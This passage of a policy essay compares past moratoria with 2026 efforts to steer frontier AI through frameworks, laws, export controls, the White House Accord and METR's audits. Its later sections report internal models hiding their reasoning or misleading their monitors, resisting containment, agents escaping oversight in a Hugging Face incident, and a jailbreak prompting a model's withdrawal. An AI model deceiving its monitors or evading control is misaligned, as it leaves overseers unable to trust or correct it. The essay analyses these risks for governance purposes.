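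In February 1975, about 150 scientists met for four days at the Asilomar conference center in California, along with lawyers and 16 journalists. According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, they concluded, though not unanimously, that the research should proceed under strict guidelines. Their main principle, according to *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment*, was that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible. They sorted experiments by danger and assigned each class its own precautions, which included using bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The U.S. National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued detailed guidelines in July 1976, two years after the letter.

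So the halt produced usable rules, and it ended because they were ready. NIH began relaxing them within a few years as experiments proved safer than people had feared. But the rules bound only researchers with NIH money. Genentech, the first company built on the technique, opened in 1976 and could choose whether to follow them. By 1978 its scientists and their partners had bacteria making human insulin.

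There is little sign that the halt made the public complacent. In the summer of 1976, the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own moratorium on the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT, and lifted it the next year after a panel of residents studied the question. Members of Congress introduced a string of bills. Many people first heard of the danger because scientists had stopped work over it, so the halt seems to have spread alarm. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, describe Asilomar as the start of an exceptional era in the public discussion of science policy. They had helped bring about the conference, but events in Cambridge support their view.

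### Research that makes viruses more dangerous

Gain-of-function experiments give a virus new abilities, such as spreading more easily between mammals, so that scientists can learn which natural mutations to watch for. Akst recounts in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* that researchers stopped such work on H5N1 bird flu for a year in 2012, after two groups made the virus spread through the air between ferrets. Two years later, accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories prompted the U.S. government to act.

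In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more contagious in mammals. The health department, HHS, also stopped projects already under way under contract, but only asked scientists with grants to pause theirs.

The pause affected few projects. At a meeting of the government's biosecurity advisers that November, officials expected it to apply to about 18, according to NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014). Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that the final count was 21 and that NIH later exempted 10 of them case by case, which left 11.

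Much related work continued during the pause, which did not cover the tracking of natural viruses or privately funded research. An internal board at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention decided that the pause applied to none of the agency's own projects, and the Department of Agriculture decided the same about its bird flu work. In 2016 NIH also let the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance and its partners at the Wuhan Institute of Virology continue building hybrid bat coronaviruses, after deciding that the experiments fell outside the pause's definition. That decision became widely known only in 2021, when politicians and scientists argued over whether it had been correct. Nobody seems to have polled the public about the pause while it lasted, but someone who knew only that the government had "paused gain-of-function research" would have been surprised by how much continued.

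The government expected to weigh the risks and benefits for about a year. It took three, and ended the pause in December 2017 with a procedure for reviewing each proposal. The head of NIH, Francis Collins, said this was "just a way of regularizing the process" and not a particularly significant change. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a critic of the experiments, called the formal review "a small step forward" but thought it should have ruled them out, and wanted the moratorium extended to privately funded experiments.

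The halt on gain-of-function research seemed to be over when Barnett wrote about it. But a presidential order in May 2025 suspended federal funding again, and the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) now prohibits federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Most of the old gaps remain. Private funding is still legal, although officials are considering how to address it, and scientists may still design dangerous microbes on a computer as long as no country or institution on a U.S. list of concern takes part. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy's broad definitions will hamper the response to future outbreaks.

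### The test ban of 1963

The nuclear test ban is the closest historical test of the "false sense of control" objection, because governments stopped a visible part of a dangerous activity and continued the rest.

In late 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union informally stopped all their nuclear tests, including underground ones. France, which had not joined, exploded its first bomb in 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and within two months had set off the largest bomb ever exploded. The United States resumed too, and in 1962 the two countries carried out 175 tests, more than in any other year. Barnett describes the 1958 moratorium as one on above-ground tests that a treaty later made permanent, but it collapsed in 1961 and a burst of activity followed, much as Belrose predicts for an AI pause.

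The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 was a second attempt with a narrower scope. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests stayed legal, mainly because the two sides could not agree on how many inspections they needed to tell a small explosion from an earthquake. The Arms Control Association's tally gives these totals:

| Country | Tests through 1963 | Tests from 1964 on | Average per year, before and after |
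|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 347 | 683 | 18, then 24 |
| Soviet Union | 221 | 494 | 15, then 18 |
| Britain | 23 | 22 | 2, then less than 1 |

The superpowers tested nuclear weapons more often, on average, under the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty (from 1964 to each country's last test) than before it (from each country's first test to the end of 1963). Designers also went on developing new warheads, and the Soviet stockpile grew from roughly 4,000 weapons in 1963 to about 40,000 in the mid-1980s.

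The test ban treaty reduced fallout. The United Nations committee that studies radiation estimates that the average person's yearly dose from test fallout peaked in 1963 at 0.11 millisieverts, about a twentieth of the natural background, and has since fallen to about 0.005. The dose would have fallen faster if France and China had signed the treaty. France tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

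The change in public concern matters most here. In *From Activism to Apathy*, the historian Paul Boyer (1984) reports that 64% of Americans named nuclear war as the country's most urgent problem in 1959, but only 16% did in 1964, and the subject soon disappeared from the surveys. Boyer attributes this partly to an "illusion of diminished risk", to which the treaty contributed. Some experts were also reassured. In 1963 the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* moved its Doomsday Clock, a symbol of how close its editors think the world is to catastrophe, from seven minutes before midnight back to twelve.

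This is better evidence for the objection than anything from psychology, but the treaty doesn't explain all of the fall in the polls. The fall spans five years that also include the peaceful end of the Cuban missile crisis, and Boyer gives other causes, including the Vietnam War, which soon absorbed many activists' energy. A survey question about the most urgent problem measures attention, and people can turn to something else without deciding that they are safe. People were also right to feel safer from fallout, which had been many parents' most immediate fear.

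President Kennedy tried to prevent a false impression by telling Americans on television that the treaty was "not the millennium" and would not eliminate the danger of war. In the carbon tax experiments described earlier, plainly stating a weak measure's limits restored support for the stronger one. Kennedy was the most prominent speaker in the country, yet concern faded despite his statement. A warning at the start may do little once the visible harm is gone and nobody repeats the warning.

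The objection's first two claims hold up fairly well for the 1963 test ban, since much of the danger continued and many people worried less about it. The third claim, that their calm kept them from getting something better, is plausible but unproven. A ban on all tests had to wait until 1996, and that treaty has still not entered into force. But disagreement over inspections had blocked a complete ban before 1963, when the public was still worried. Kennedy also had to promise a vigorous program of underground testing to win over the military and the Senate, so the testing that followed was partly a concession that officials knowingly made to get the treaty. Arms control also continued, with the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and the first limits on missiles in 1972.

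### Germany's nuclear moratorium

On 14 March 2011, three days after an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan, Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a three-month suspension of a recent decision to let German reactors run longer. The next day the government ordered the seven oldest reactors to shut down during a safety review. An eighth reactor was already out of service, and the other nine kept running.

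The government used the time for two inquiries. Its reactor safety experts reported in May that German plants were fairly robust and found no fault that required closing them at once. A separate ethics commission, with members from the churches, universities and industry, recommended leaving nuclear power within a decade. The government followed the commission's advice, and by August a new law had permanently closed the eight idle reactors and set closing dates for the rest. The last three shut down in April 2023.

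Germany's three-month pause became a permanent exit from nuclear power, as Barnett says, but an earlier government had put a phase-out into law in 2002, after decades of protest. That law would have closed the last reactors at about the same time. Merkel's government had postponed the closures only in late 2010. The moratorium suspended that postponement, and the new law largely restored the earlier plan. Germany is therefore good evidence that a pause can become permanent when a large and well-organized part of the public already wants it to, but weaker evidence that pauses become permanent by themselves.

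Closing Germany's reactors removed the risk of an accident at them, so people were right to feel safer from one. But power companies burned more coal and gas than they otherwise would have. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha (2019) estimated that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. Such deaths attract far less notice than a reactor accident. A voter who looked only at nuclear safety would have overestimated how much safer the country had become, though no survey shows how many did.

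### Would an AI pause become permanent?

Barnett's division fits recombinant DNA, but it fits other cases less well. The halt to virus research moved from one side of the division to the other within a decade, and the 1958 test moratorium failed before a different agreement replaced it. Barnett also lists a 2013 "moratorium on genetic screening" as a halt soon lifted, but this was an order to a single company, 23andMe, to stop selling health reports that regulators had not approved. The company began selling some of them again in 2015.

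The bans on cloning people and editing embryos are better examples of the extension by default that Barnett fears. In the United States, Congress blocks clinical trials of embryo editing through a clause in its yearly spending law. The clause expires unless renewed, and Congress has kept renewing it since 2015. But few people want to buy embryo editing, and no large industry lobbies against the clause.

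The halts that lasted had determined supporters, and most people lost little from them, or little that they noticed. An AI pause might easily find determined supporters too, but companies, investors and armed forces would lose a lot from it and would push every year to end it. Barnett argues that countries would break an international pause because the gains from AI are huge. The same incentive makes it less likely that a pause would last by inertia. His worry is most convincing for a pause that ends only when somebody proves that AI is safe, because even a government eager to resume development could not meet that condition.

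### Could development restart?

The forum writer wolajacy expects a pause to bring on an AI winter, and worries more about money than law. In a November 2026 post, wolajacy attributes AI progress to steadily improving chips and rapidly growing investment, and argues that investment depends on momentum, debt prices and market mood, and that "markets are easily spooked". Without that investment, progress would depend on better chips alone.

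Epoch AI's growth rates, fivefold a year for training compute and 1.49-fold for chip performance per dollar, give a sense of how much slower that would be. If companies kept their spending level, a fivefold increase would take

log 5 / log 1.49 ≈ 4 years

instead of one. That would be a severe slowdown, and falling spending would make it worse. But the calculation leaves out better training methods, as wolajacy's two forces do, and those have lately contributed about as much as hardware. Progress would be slow by today's standards and quite fast by those of most industries.

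Three weeks before wolajacy's post, Grace had said this kind of worry seemed "kind of crazy" because forever is a long time and, if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are "probably not going to forget about it". Grace also thinks the fear treats people today as far more capable of acting than their successors, as though only the present generation could be trusted to build the technology.

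The cases support Grace on forgetting. Biologists went straight back to recombinant DNA research. When the U.S. pause on virus research ended, the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier immediately hoped to resubmit his proposals. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing at full strength after a pause of almost three years. In each case the people, equipment and knowledge had stayed in place.

German engineers haven't forgotten how nuclear power works either, but the country has not restarted its reactors. The owners have begun dismantling them, many of the operators have retired or changed jobs, and other sources now supply the electricity. A society can remember how a technology works and still find it expensive to resume. After a pause of a year or two, AI would probably look more like recombinant DNA, because companies could keep using their chips and employing their staff to serve existing models.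 After twenty years it might look more like German nuclear power, except that a rival country could restart first, and few governments would then keep their own industry closed.

### How is AI different?

| Technology | Who had to stop | Commercial value at the time | How outsiders could notice the work | How hard it was to copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | A small field, mostly in universities | Almost none yet | Publications and word of mouth | Easy for trained biologists |
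| Gain-of-function research, 2014 | 21 projects with federal money | Very little | Funding applications | Possible for a well-equipped laboratory |
| Above-ground nuclear tests, 1963 | Three governments | None | Radioactive debris in the air | Required a bomb |
| German reactors, 2011 | Four companies with 17 reactors | More than a fifth of the country's electricity | Anyone could see the plants | Years and billions of euros |
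| Frontier AI, 2026 | A few leading companies and many followers | Approaching $1 trillion a year in spending on chips and data centers | Large sites are visible, but not what the chips are doing | A finished model can be copied in hours |

AI has few enough leading developers for an agreement, about as few as in the cases where halts worked. Almost everything else makes AI harder to halt. The scientists of 1974 gave up a few months of experiments, before anyone had built a business on the work. Kennedy and Khrushchev could both detect a forbidden explosion from thousands of miles away, so neither had to trust the other's word. Governments also cannot recall open-weight models once they are released, whereas they can close a reactor permanently.

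When work can be done in secret, a halt can fail for years before anyone can prove it. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*), banned a whole class of weapons but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and went on to build the largest biological weapons program in history, with tens of thousands of staff. The United States said it suspected a violation in 1980, after an anthrax outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, and from 1984 its official reports accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention. But it had no proof, and Western governments learned the program's true size only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. This is a more worrying precedent for AI than the test ban, because a company or government could hide a change in what its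 chips are computing far more easily than a nuclear explosion.

These differences make it unwise to predict from four cases how long an AI pause would last or whether it would hold. But in every case, people carried on with whatever the halt did not cover, and this often carried the same risk. Nuclear testing moved underground, genetic engineering developed in companies that the guidelines did not bind, virus research continued under exemptions and other budgets, and German power stations burned more coal. This pattern applies to AI too, because it doesn't depend on secrecy, the number of developers or how easily others can copy the work. Higher commercial value strengthens the incentive to carry on. A government that capped large training runs should expect companies to put more money and talent into smaller runs, further training of existing models and automated research, and would need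 to measure all three from the first day.

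## How much control has steering given so far?

Steering, unlike a halt to frontier AI, has a track record. Leading AI companies have published safety frameworks since 2023, California and the European Union have rules in force for frontier models, and in June 2026 the U.S. government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. Critics of a moratorium ask how much danger would remain under one and whether people would notice it, and the same questions apply to steering.

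### How should each tool reduce harm?

A company safety framework sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as helping a beginner make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the company must have ready for each. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections because it could not rule out that the model had reached one of these thresholds. So a framework can change what a company does. But the company sets the thresholds, judges whether a model has reached them and can rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did when it dropped its promise to pause.

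Tests before release should reveal dangerous abilities while the developer can still fix the model or hold it back. Anthropic and OpenAI have let a center in the U.S. Commerce Department, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their models since 2024, and many other leading laboratories have since agreed to the same, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. This testing is voluntary. An audit can cover more than a test, because auditors also check whether a company's monitoring, security and safety procedures work as it claims, but tests and audits reduce harm only if somebody acts on the results.

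American state laws mostly require disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must send the state reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The fine for a violation is up to $1 million, which is very little for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the law works mainly through publicity. New York and Illinois have also passed transparency laws.

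The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations must normally evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission has been able since August 2026 to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue, or $1.5 billion for a company with revenue of $50 billion. It can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is too short a time to judge how well they work.

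Liability makes a company pay for harm its model causes, which gives it a reason to prevent the harm, but this works poorly for the largest dangers. Suppose a release has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, so the expected damage is $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay more than it owns, so its expected bill is at most $10 billion. Liability therefore gives the company at most a tenth of the financial incentive it should have, and no incentive to prevent a disaster that would leave nobody alive to sue.

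Export controls are meant to keep advanced chips, and more recently models, away from rival states. Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can work only at certain chokepoints once a model's parameters are public.

| Tool | Can an outsider stop a model? | Does it reach models used only inside the company? |
|---|---|---|
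| Company framework | No | If the company chooses |
| Voluntary test before release | No | Usually not |
| Voluntary outside audit | No | If the company gives access |
| California's SB 53 | No, but the state can seek fines | Yes, through summaries of the risks |
| EU AI Act | Yes, on the European market | Mostly not |
| Liability | A court might, usually after harm | Yes, once they do damage |
| U.S. export controls | Yes, for foreign users | Yes, for foreign employees |

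### Amodei's proposal for AI on the model of aviation

In June 2026, Dario Amodei proposed going beyond the transparency laws that Anthropic had mainly supported until then. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, so a detailed law written then could have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. He now considers the dangers clear enough for binding rules, largely because Anthropic's model Mythos Preview showed how much damage frontier models could do to computer security.

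His example is the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which has to certify a new type of airliner before airlines can fly passengers in it. For AI, he proposes the following:

- A qualified third party must test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.
- The government can block or deter the deployment of a model whose risks are unacceptable, but only on those four grounds and with protections against political favoritism.
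- The tester can be a government agency or a private organization that the government authorizes and inspects.
- Developers must protect their models' parameters from theft and promptly report safety incidents in the four areas.

A bad test result could then have a consequence the company does not control, which most existing tools don't provide. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* reported that the ideas went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, and predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Strict rules may well favor big companies, but that doesn't make the tests less useful.

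Aviation also shows how certification can fail. The FAA let Boeing's own employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and approved the plane in 2017. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, partly because regulators had not fully understood a new flight control system. Governments then grounded the plane and required changes before it flew again. Letting private organizations test AI would carry a similar risk, particularly if developers choose and pay them. Regulators could correct the failure with the 737 MAX because they could ground every plane, which no one could do with an open-weight model.

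A more basic difference is that a model can do damage while its developer is still training or testing it, whereas a new airliner endangers few people until it flies. The blocking power Amodei proposes applies to deployment. He accepts that governments may soon need stronger measures if the most powerful systems come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes.

Anthropic later seemed to want the government to have a weaker power to block AI systems. In October, a draft bill it had circulated in Congress leaked. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, quotes the safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who thought the bill would set "an enormously high bar" for the government to block a company's systems and override significant parts of state law. Amodei conceded that Anthropic could have better handled this and some other matters on Calvin's list.

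### Did Washington gain control over releases?

The U.S. government had meanwhile begun to influence releases without a new law. Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, directed a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework under which developers give the government access to models for up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). Participation was to be voluntary, and the order ruled out any mandatory license. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the order could not lawfully have created one anyway, because it did not rely on an existing statute and Congress had not passed a new one.

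Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Its letter barred all foreign nationals, including those employed by Anthropic, from using them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everyone, according to *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026). The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Anthropic AI Models* (Addington, 2026) reported on 1 July that the public would regain access to Fable 5 that day, 19 days after the letter.

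OpenAI was more cautious with its next model, GPT-5.6. At the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners on 26 June, and the administration approved a broad launch by 8 July. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that companies can hardly treat the framework as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Adam Conner, who wrote it, works for the think tank and made a similar case in the legal publication Lawfare in October.

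In June, the government delayed or interrupted releases by two leading American developers. This was real control over companies, but how much it reduced the danger is harder to say. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision against Anthropic arbitrary. Amazon's report of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards, apparently triggered the decision. There was no formal testing process or agreed threshold for what made a model too dangerous, and people could still get comparable abilities elsewhere. The added safeguards may have helped, but without a published test, outsiders can't tell how much.

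The rules for later releases are also secret. The administration reportedly finalized its framework in early August and declined to publish it. On 9 September a coalition asked Trump to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). A month later, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. A secret standard makes a false sense of control more likely, because people can see that the government is reviewing models but not what it looks for.

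Secrecy also makes the power easier to abuse. Conner points out that a president could give one political party early access to a model before an election, or let a favored company release a product while holding back its rival's. The James Madison Institute, on the other side of American politics, also warns that any power to block releases will become a political tool. This is why Amodei would limit the power to four named risks and Conner wants judicial review.

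Trump's AI framework doesn't cover open models or Chinese developers. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the consultant Joseph Hoefer said of two Chinese models, "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen."

Early access can still serve as a warning, because open-weight models lag about four months behind closed ones. If government testers get a closed model thirty days before release and find that it can break into hospital networks, hospitals might have about five months to prepare before anyone with enough hardware can run something similar. The government couldn't control the open-weight model, but it could reduce the damage.

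### A voluntary accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of leading AI companies agreed to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments include independent audits and protection against AI systems gaining access to other systems unintentionally, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. The commitments are only morally binding, so no court will enforce them. The United States would keep relying on self-regulation, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

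The companies added dates in December, after a meeting with the government's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX each agreed to do:

| What each company will do | By when |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | End of December 2026 |
| Engage an auditor from outside | End of December 2026 |
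| Publish a timetable for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| Try to have independent directors meet and check whether it is complying | End of January 2027 |

These dates make it easier to see whether a company has kept its promises. If one of the six has no auditor on 1 January, the missed deadline will be obvious. But the commitments are still voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

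The order of the deadlines is also odd, because the companies will hire auditors a month before they need to have the minimum standards. The companies set those standards themselves, whereas an accountant who audits a listed company checks its books against rules that the company did not write, and the company has to publish the result every year. Under the Accord, an auditor could truthfully report that a company met its standards even if they were too low. None of the five commitments lets an auditor delay a model.

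The Accord could still lead to stronger rules. Once six companies have teams, auditors and written standards, legislators can compare the standards and make the best ones compulsory. It is too early to count that as control, because the first deadline is still weeks away.

### What outside reviewers could and could not establish

Outside review of frontier companies has begun. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally, and described it in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Later that year, it reviewed parts of a long report in which Anthropic assessed its own models.

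By then, Anthropic had slightly raised its assessment of the risk from its models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) judged the risk of misaligned models contributing to a catastrophe "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers models up to 15 July, rated the risk from misalignment as low instead of very low. It argues that the models are unlikely to be good at doing harm unnoticed, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage from most kinds of bad behavior.

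METR published its review of this argument on 20 October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

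The reason for a low risk rating matters as much as the rating. A developer that can train a model reliably and catch its mistakes may be able to keep the next model safe too, but if a model is safe only because it can't yet do great harm, that protection weakens with every improvement. METR attributes most of the current safety to limited capability, so steering deserves only part of the credit.

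The reviewers also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would therefore have had too much confidence in the company's safeguards.

METR's reviewers described their work as "relatively lightweight" and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic let the review appear without redactions, so the arrangement did produce public criticism of the company, but Anthropic could have vetoed publication.

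METR had much more access for its second review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The August report lists an update to the threshold for automating AI research. The new version may be better, but a threshold gives a weak warning if people can't agree afterward whether a model has crossed it.

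Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's research speed to avoid helping other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, but it poses a lasting problem for audits of AI companies, because the details an outsider needs to check a claim can be the same ones a rival could use.

Reviews also take time. METR published the October review 14 weeks after the date Anthropic's report covered, and Anthropic kept working on new models in the meantime. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

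Ajeya Cotra thinks much of the talk about verification is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to confirm or disprove, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model may score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to do so. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that other scientists can judge both the company and the investigators. The auditors the six companies hire by 31 December will face the same shortage of methods.

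### What does a passed test tell people?

A simple calculation shows how much a passed test should reassure people. Suppose that before any test there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous, and that a safe model passes 95% of the time. If the test misses a share *m* of dangerous models, the chance that a model that passes is dangerous is:

0.2*m* / (0.2*m* + 0.8 × 0.95)

| Dangerous models that the test misses | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
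|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 11.6% |
| 90% | 19.1% |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is general. Passing a good test is a reason to worry less about a model. If the test misses nine in ten dangerous models, a pass barely lowers the chance that the model is dangerous, even though the public hears the same announcement.

The tests' miss rate probably rises as models improve, if testers keep using the same methods. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or written misleading accounts of it for the people monitoring them. Regulators who rely on these tests would then need new ones for each generation of models.

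### Models that stay inside the company

Mills reported in Axios on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. The report drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, sometimes perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models entirely.

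The sources are anonymous, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show what share of the staff agree. But the companies' answers were not very reassuring. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even at a cost, and that it had delayed the main training of a recent model to improve security.

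Some people have suggested keeping the most powerful models inside the companies and selling only products built with them. An Anthropic spokesperson answered, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Holding a model back prevents the public from misusing it, but the model could still escape, sabotage the company's research, help build a successor with the same faults, or be stolen.

A rule on releases would not have applied to the model behind the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI had not released it. OpenAI's own oversight did not contain the agents in time, and METR's outside investigation could only explain afterward what had gone wrong.

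Stricter rules on release could make this worse. If a company can't sell its best model until the model passes a demanding test, it may keep using the model for its own research, and fewer outsiders would see how the model behaves. During past halts, people similarly put more effort into whatever the rules left out.

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes that the rules for frontier AI cover large developers instead of particular models or their uses. A regulator could then examine how a company trains, stores and uses its models, whether or not it sells them. The regulator would need skilled inspectors with access to some of the industry's most valuable secrets.

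### Does steering give a false sense of control?

The objection to a halt is that much of the risk remains, people believe that it doesn't, and this belief leads them to neglect something better. The first point clearly applies to steering in 2026. Internal models are hard to control, Washington's framework leaves out open models, and METR attributes today's low risk mostly to the models' limits.

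There is much less evidence that people feel protected. Conner describes growing public distrust of AI, and employees at the leading companies are worried. Officials are more likely to be too confident, because they see an accord, a task force and a list of deadlines, and may not read the reviewers' doubts about the evidence. But Trump dismissed the critics' fears two weeks before he signed the Accord, so it can't have been what first persuaded him that the danger was small.

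That also makes the third part hard to prove. The Accord came 17 days after Amodei called for a slower pace, and a politician who wanted to avoid slowing down could point to it as an alternative. In the carbon tax experiments, a weak measure reduced support for a strong one in this way. Still, Trump had rejected a slowdown before the Accord. The United States also had no federal law on frontier models before 2026, so the Accord did not replace one.

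A federal law can cancel state laws on the same subject, as Anthropic's leaked draft would have done in part. Because of this, Mowshowitz thought the draft was not clearly better than no law at all. If Congress replaced enforceable state duties with weaker federal ones, the public would lose protection even if nobody misunderstood the new law.

Supporters of steering can point to changes it has brought about. Anthropic added safeguards before bringing back Fable 5, and OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 to a small group. After the summer's incidents, both companies reported that, to improve safety, they had slowed some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. In October Amodei answered Calvin with a list of steps that had cost Anthropic money, including strict filters against biological weapons and a delay in releasing Mythos. Some of these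 steps slowed development slightly, so the difference between steering and slowing is one of degree.

Steering is also easier to correct than a halt. When the government decided that Anthropic's new safeguards were good enough, it lifted its controls within three weeks. If a test misses something, the testers can change it before the next model. People also keep the benefits of AI, which in 2026 included a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years. An Anthropic mathematician presented the proof using an unreleased version of Claude, so some of the benefits come from the same internal models that worry the companies' employees.

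Critics reply that most of these changes depended on the companies' own choice or on pressure from one administration. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a building that also hosts some of them. The rules for financial auditors would treat such relationships as a conflict of interest. Gyges was responding to Anthropic's promise to give evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which would improve their access but not their authority.

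Gyges is right that METR can't stop Anthropic from doing anything, but that doesn't mean its reviews are useless or that they mainly reassure people. METR published the view that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate, and anyone who read the review closely would have been more worried about the company's safeguards afterward. The greater danger is that officials will remember only "risk is low".

The two sides also differ about how much time there is to correct mistakes. A tool that improves after each failure works well as long as the failures are survivable, as the 2026 incidents were. If METR is right that models have been safe mostly because they were limited, companies and governments have to make the other protections work before those limits disappear. Under the current arrangements, an auditor who finds in February 2027 that a company's protections don't work can report it, but the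 company decides how to respond.

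## Can a slower pace and steering be combined?

An auditor's warning is more useful if somebody can slow the company down in response. In 2026, many people inside the AI companies began asking for that ability. They want development to continue, with tests and audits, but only as fast as safety work can keep up.

### Asking for the option

In June, the Anthropic Institute, a research group within Anthropic, published *When AI builds itself* by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. It argued that everyone would benefit from having "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. It called for the means to pause, though Hahn and others took this as a call for a pause. Favaro and Clark promised little on Anthropic's behalf, saying only that they expected the company to slow down or stop if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so too.

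They thought this would be hard to arrange because several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions, and training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Their precedent was the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which American and Soviet inspectors checked that the other side had destroyed its weapons. The treaty shows that rivals can accept inspections, but it collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of violating it.

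The next month, employees of several AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier". They wanted the U.S. government to help develop the technical tools and international arrangements for slowing automated AI research, in case that became necessary. They didn't ask for a slowdown either. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI described the goal as "increased capacity to understand and possibly pace" such research.

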